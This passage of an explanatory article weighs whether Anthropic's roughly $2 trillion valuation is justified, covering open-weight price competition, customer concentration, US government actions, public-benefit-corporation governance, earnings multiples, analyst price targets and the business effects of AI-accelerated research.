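Damodaran writes that by the third quarter OpenAI's market share had risen and some businesses had moved to cheaper open-source models. According to Dina, Anthropic's leading model cost more than two and a half times as much to use as OpenAI's flagship in August, and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost a fraction of either. Analysts using data from the payments company Ramp found that Anthropic was still gaining share among US businesses in July. But they also found that businesses were "hitting their limit on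 AI spend", and that some had withdrawn instructions telling staff to use AI as much as possible.

In June, Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University estimated in Fortune (2026) that open-weight models were pushing down the price of running AI by 30% to 50% a year. If Anthropic had to match those cuts and still increase revenue by 50% a year, it would need to sell 2.1 to 3 times as much each year as the year before. After five years, it would be selling 45 to 243 times today's volume. Its cost per unit would also have to fall as fast as its prices to keep its margin from shrinking.

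Anthropic has not had to match those prices so far, which is the best evidence for Khan's view. Customers could also have saved money by staying with older Claude models, but they moved to the newest ones. This limits his argument too, because if customers will pay a premium only for the newest model, a rival that releases a better one can win that premium within months. Anthropic could sometimes fall behind and still have a good business, but a price of $2 trillion is justified only if that happens rarely.

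Anthropic's dependence on a few customers is less of a risk than it was. Mawson reports from the prospectus that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The top five customers' share fell from about 36% in the first quarter to 21% in the third.

### Governments and Anthropic's own priorities

The US government has already interfered with Anthropic's sales. The Department of Defense labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which can keep a supplier out of defence work, and Anthropic is fighting the label in court. In June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic, and the company briefly withdrew its two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Dina reports that two investors told the Financial Times this slowed revenue growth that month before the company recovered.

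The public accounts don't clearly show the June dip that Dina expected to see in them, because they cover whole quarters and the second quarter was very strong overall. The run rate fits what the investors said somewhat better. It rose by more than half between early April and May, then by only about 15% a month until the end of July. Growth was likely to slow anyway after such a fast spring.

The episode did little lasting damage to sales, but it matters for the valuation because it showed how quickly the government can act. An order lasting a year would hurt far more than one lasting days. Customers who had built on the withdrawn models have also learned to keep an alternative ready, which makes switching easier and weakens the advantage that Khan and Rolfes describe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists the dispute with the Pentagon among the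 risks that Anthropic describes to investors.

Anthropic may also choose to use some of the gains itself. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose. The prospectus cover describes that purpose as the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Ordinary shareholders can't overrule the directors, because the co-founders control 50.1% of the general vote and a separate trust elects most of the board.

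Damodaran dislikes this combination. According to 金融界, he said the legal form lets the company do almost anything with its investors' money, while the voting rights leave public shareholders with no influence. The sums involved so far, such as the third-quarter donation charge, have been small relative to the valuation. The structure could cost shareholders far more if Anthropic held back a profitable model for safety reasons, but it could also protect them if releasing it would have caused an accident that led governments to close the business.

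### What investors will pay for the profits

The assumed multiple of 25 times earnings is the Nasdaq-100's average in August, based on expected profits. Using the index's averages, Finshots' *Is Anthropic overvalued?* calculates that Anthropic would need a yearly profit of roughly $59 billion to $79 billion to justify a $2 trillion valuation now. That range is higher than its total revenue for the 12 months to September.

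Under the formula in Rolfes's model, an investor who wants a 10% annual return can pay 25 times next year's cash flow only if it grows 6% a year for ever. No company can outgrow the economy for ever, so in practice that multiple requires several more years of fast growth followed by slower growth. The backward calculation therefore depends on five years of rapid growth and then on buyers who expect much more growth.

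If those buyers paid only 15 times earnings, Anthropic would need to grow 66% a year instead of 50%, at a 25% margin. If they paid 34 times, the index's average multiple of past profits, it would need to grow 41%. Damodaran's assumptions imply a price of no more than about 18 times after-tax profit in 2036 (assuming a 25% tax rate). He reaches a high value today without a high multiple later, but only because he expects growth to last ten years.

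Stock analysts have mostly been optimistic since the listing. Wedbush set a target of $120 a share, Canaccord Genuity $135 and Needham $150. These targets value the company at $2.2 trillion to $2.7 trillion on the fully diluted share count. When the shares were trading below $83, Needham's Scott Berg called that price a "steal". MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reports that Rob Oliver of the investment bank Baird set a target 13% above the market price and said that sentiment about AI was "too bearish".

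Analysts normally set price targets for about a year ahead. Wedbush's target of $120 a share values the company at just under $2 trillion. To earn 10% if the shares reach that target in a year, a buyer could pay at most about $109. The shares had already passed that price by early December, so only the higher targets left much room for a good return. A target also depends partly on what the analyst thinks other investors will pay in a year, so the shares can reach it even if the company never earns the expected profits.

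Berg compares Anthropic to Meta, then called Facebook, whose shares fell 54% below their IPO price in 2012 and recovered the next year after the company learned to make money from mobile advertising. Meta's recovery shows that an early fall needn't matter, but people remember Meta because it recovered, and it listed at a small fraction of Anthropic's value, so it had far more room to grow. David Merkel, an investment manager quoted by Wang, accepted in August that Anthropic could reach $2 trillion but wondered whether it would stay there.

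### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these forecasts are for an ordinary business with unusually fast growth, but Anthropic's plan is less ordinary. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business is "closing the loop", by which he means AI that improves AI. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Rijo reports that Anthropic wrote in its 2 November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The definition is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do. In the 10 November amendment, Anthropic said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

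If AI does more of the research, Anthropic could release better models sooner and find ways to serve customers with less computing power. Better models would bring in new kinds of work, and lower computing costs would raise the margin, so two of the conditions for a $2 trillion price would become easier to meet. Anthropic could also put the extra profit into more research. The estimate of 50% annual growth might then be far too low.

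The same process could hurt shareholders. A rival that got there first could make Claude obsolete before Anthropic had paid for the computers it ordered. Armstrong expects models to lose their value even faster as AI gets better at building its successors, which would leave less time to earn back the cost of each one. Stronger models may also bring more safety work, delayed releases or another government order. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reports, and a valuation model cannot usefully include that risk.

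Dario Amodei has repeatedly called for AI companies to pace the development of new models. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. If the whole industry slowed down, each model would earn money for longer and research would cost less, but the new abilities that bring in customers would arrive later. It is hard to say whether shareholders would gain or lose overall.

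When possible outcomes vary widely, a price can be justified even if the buyer will probably lose money. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Anthropic is worth $9 trillion in five years and a 70% chance that it is worth $750 billion. The average is about $3.2 trillion, which gives a buyer at $2 trillion an expected return of about 10% a year. In this example the price is fair, but the buyer has a 70% chance of losing more than 60% of the money.
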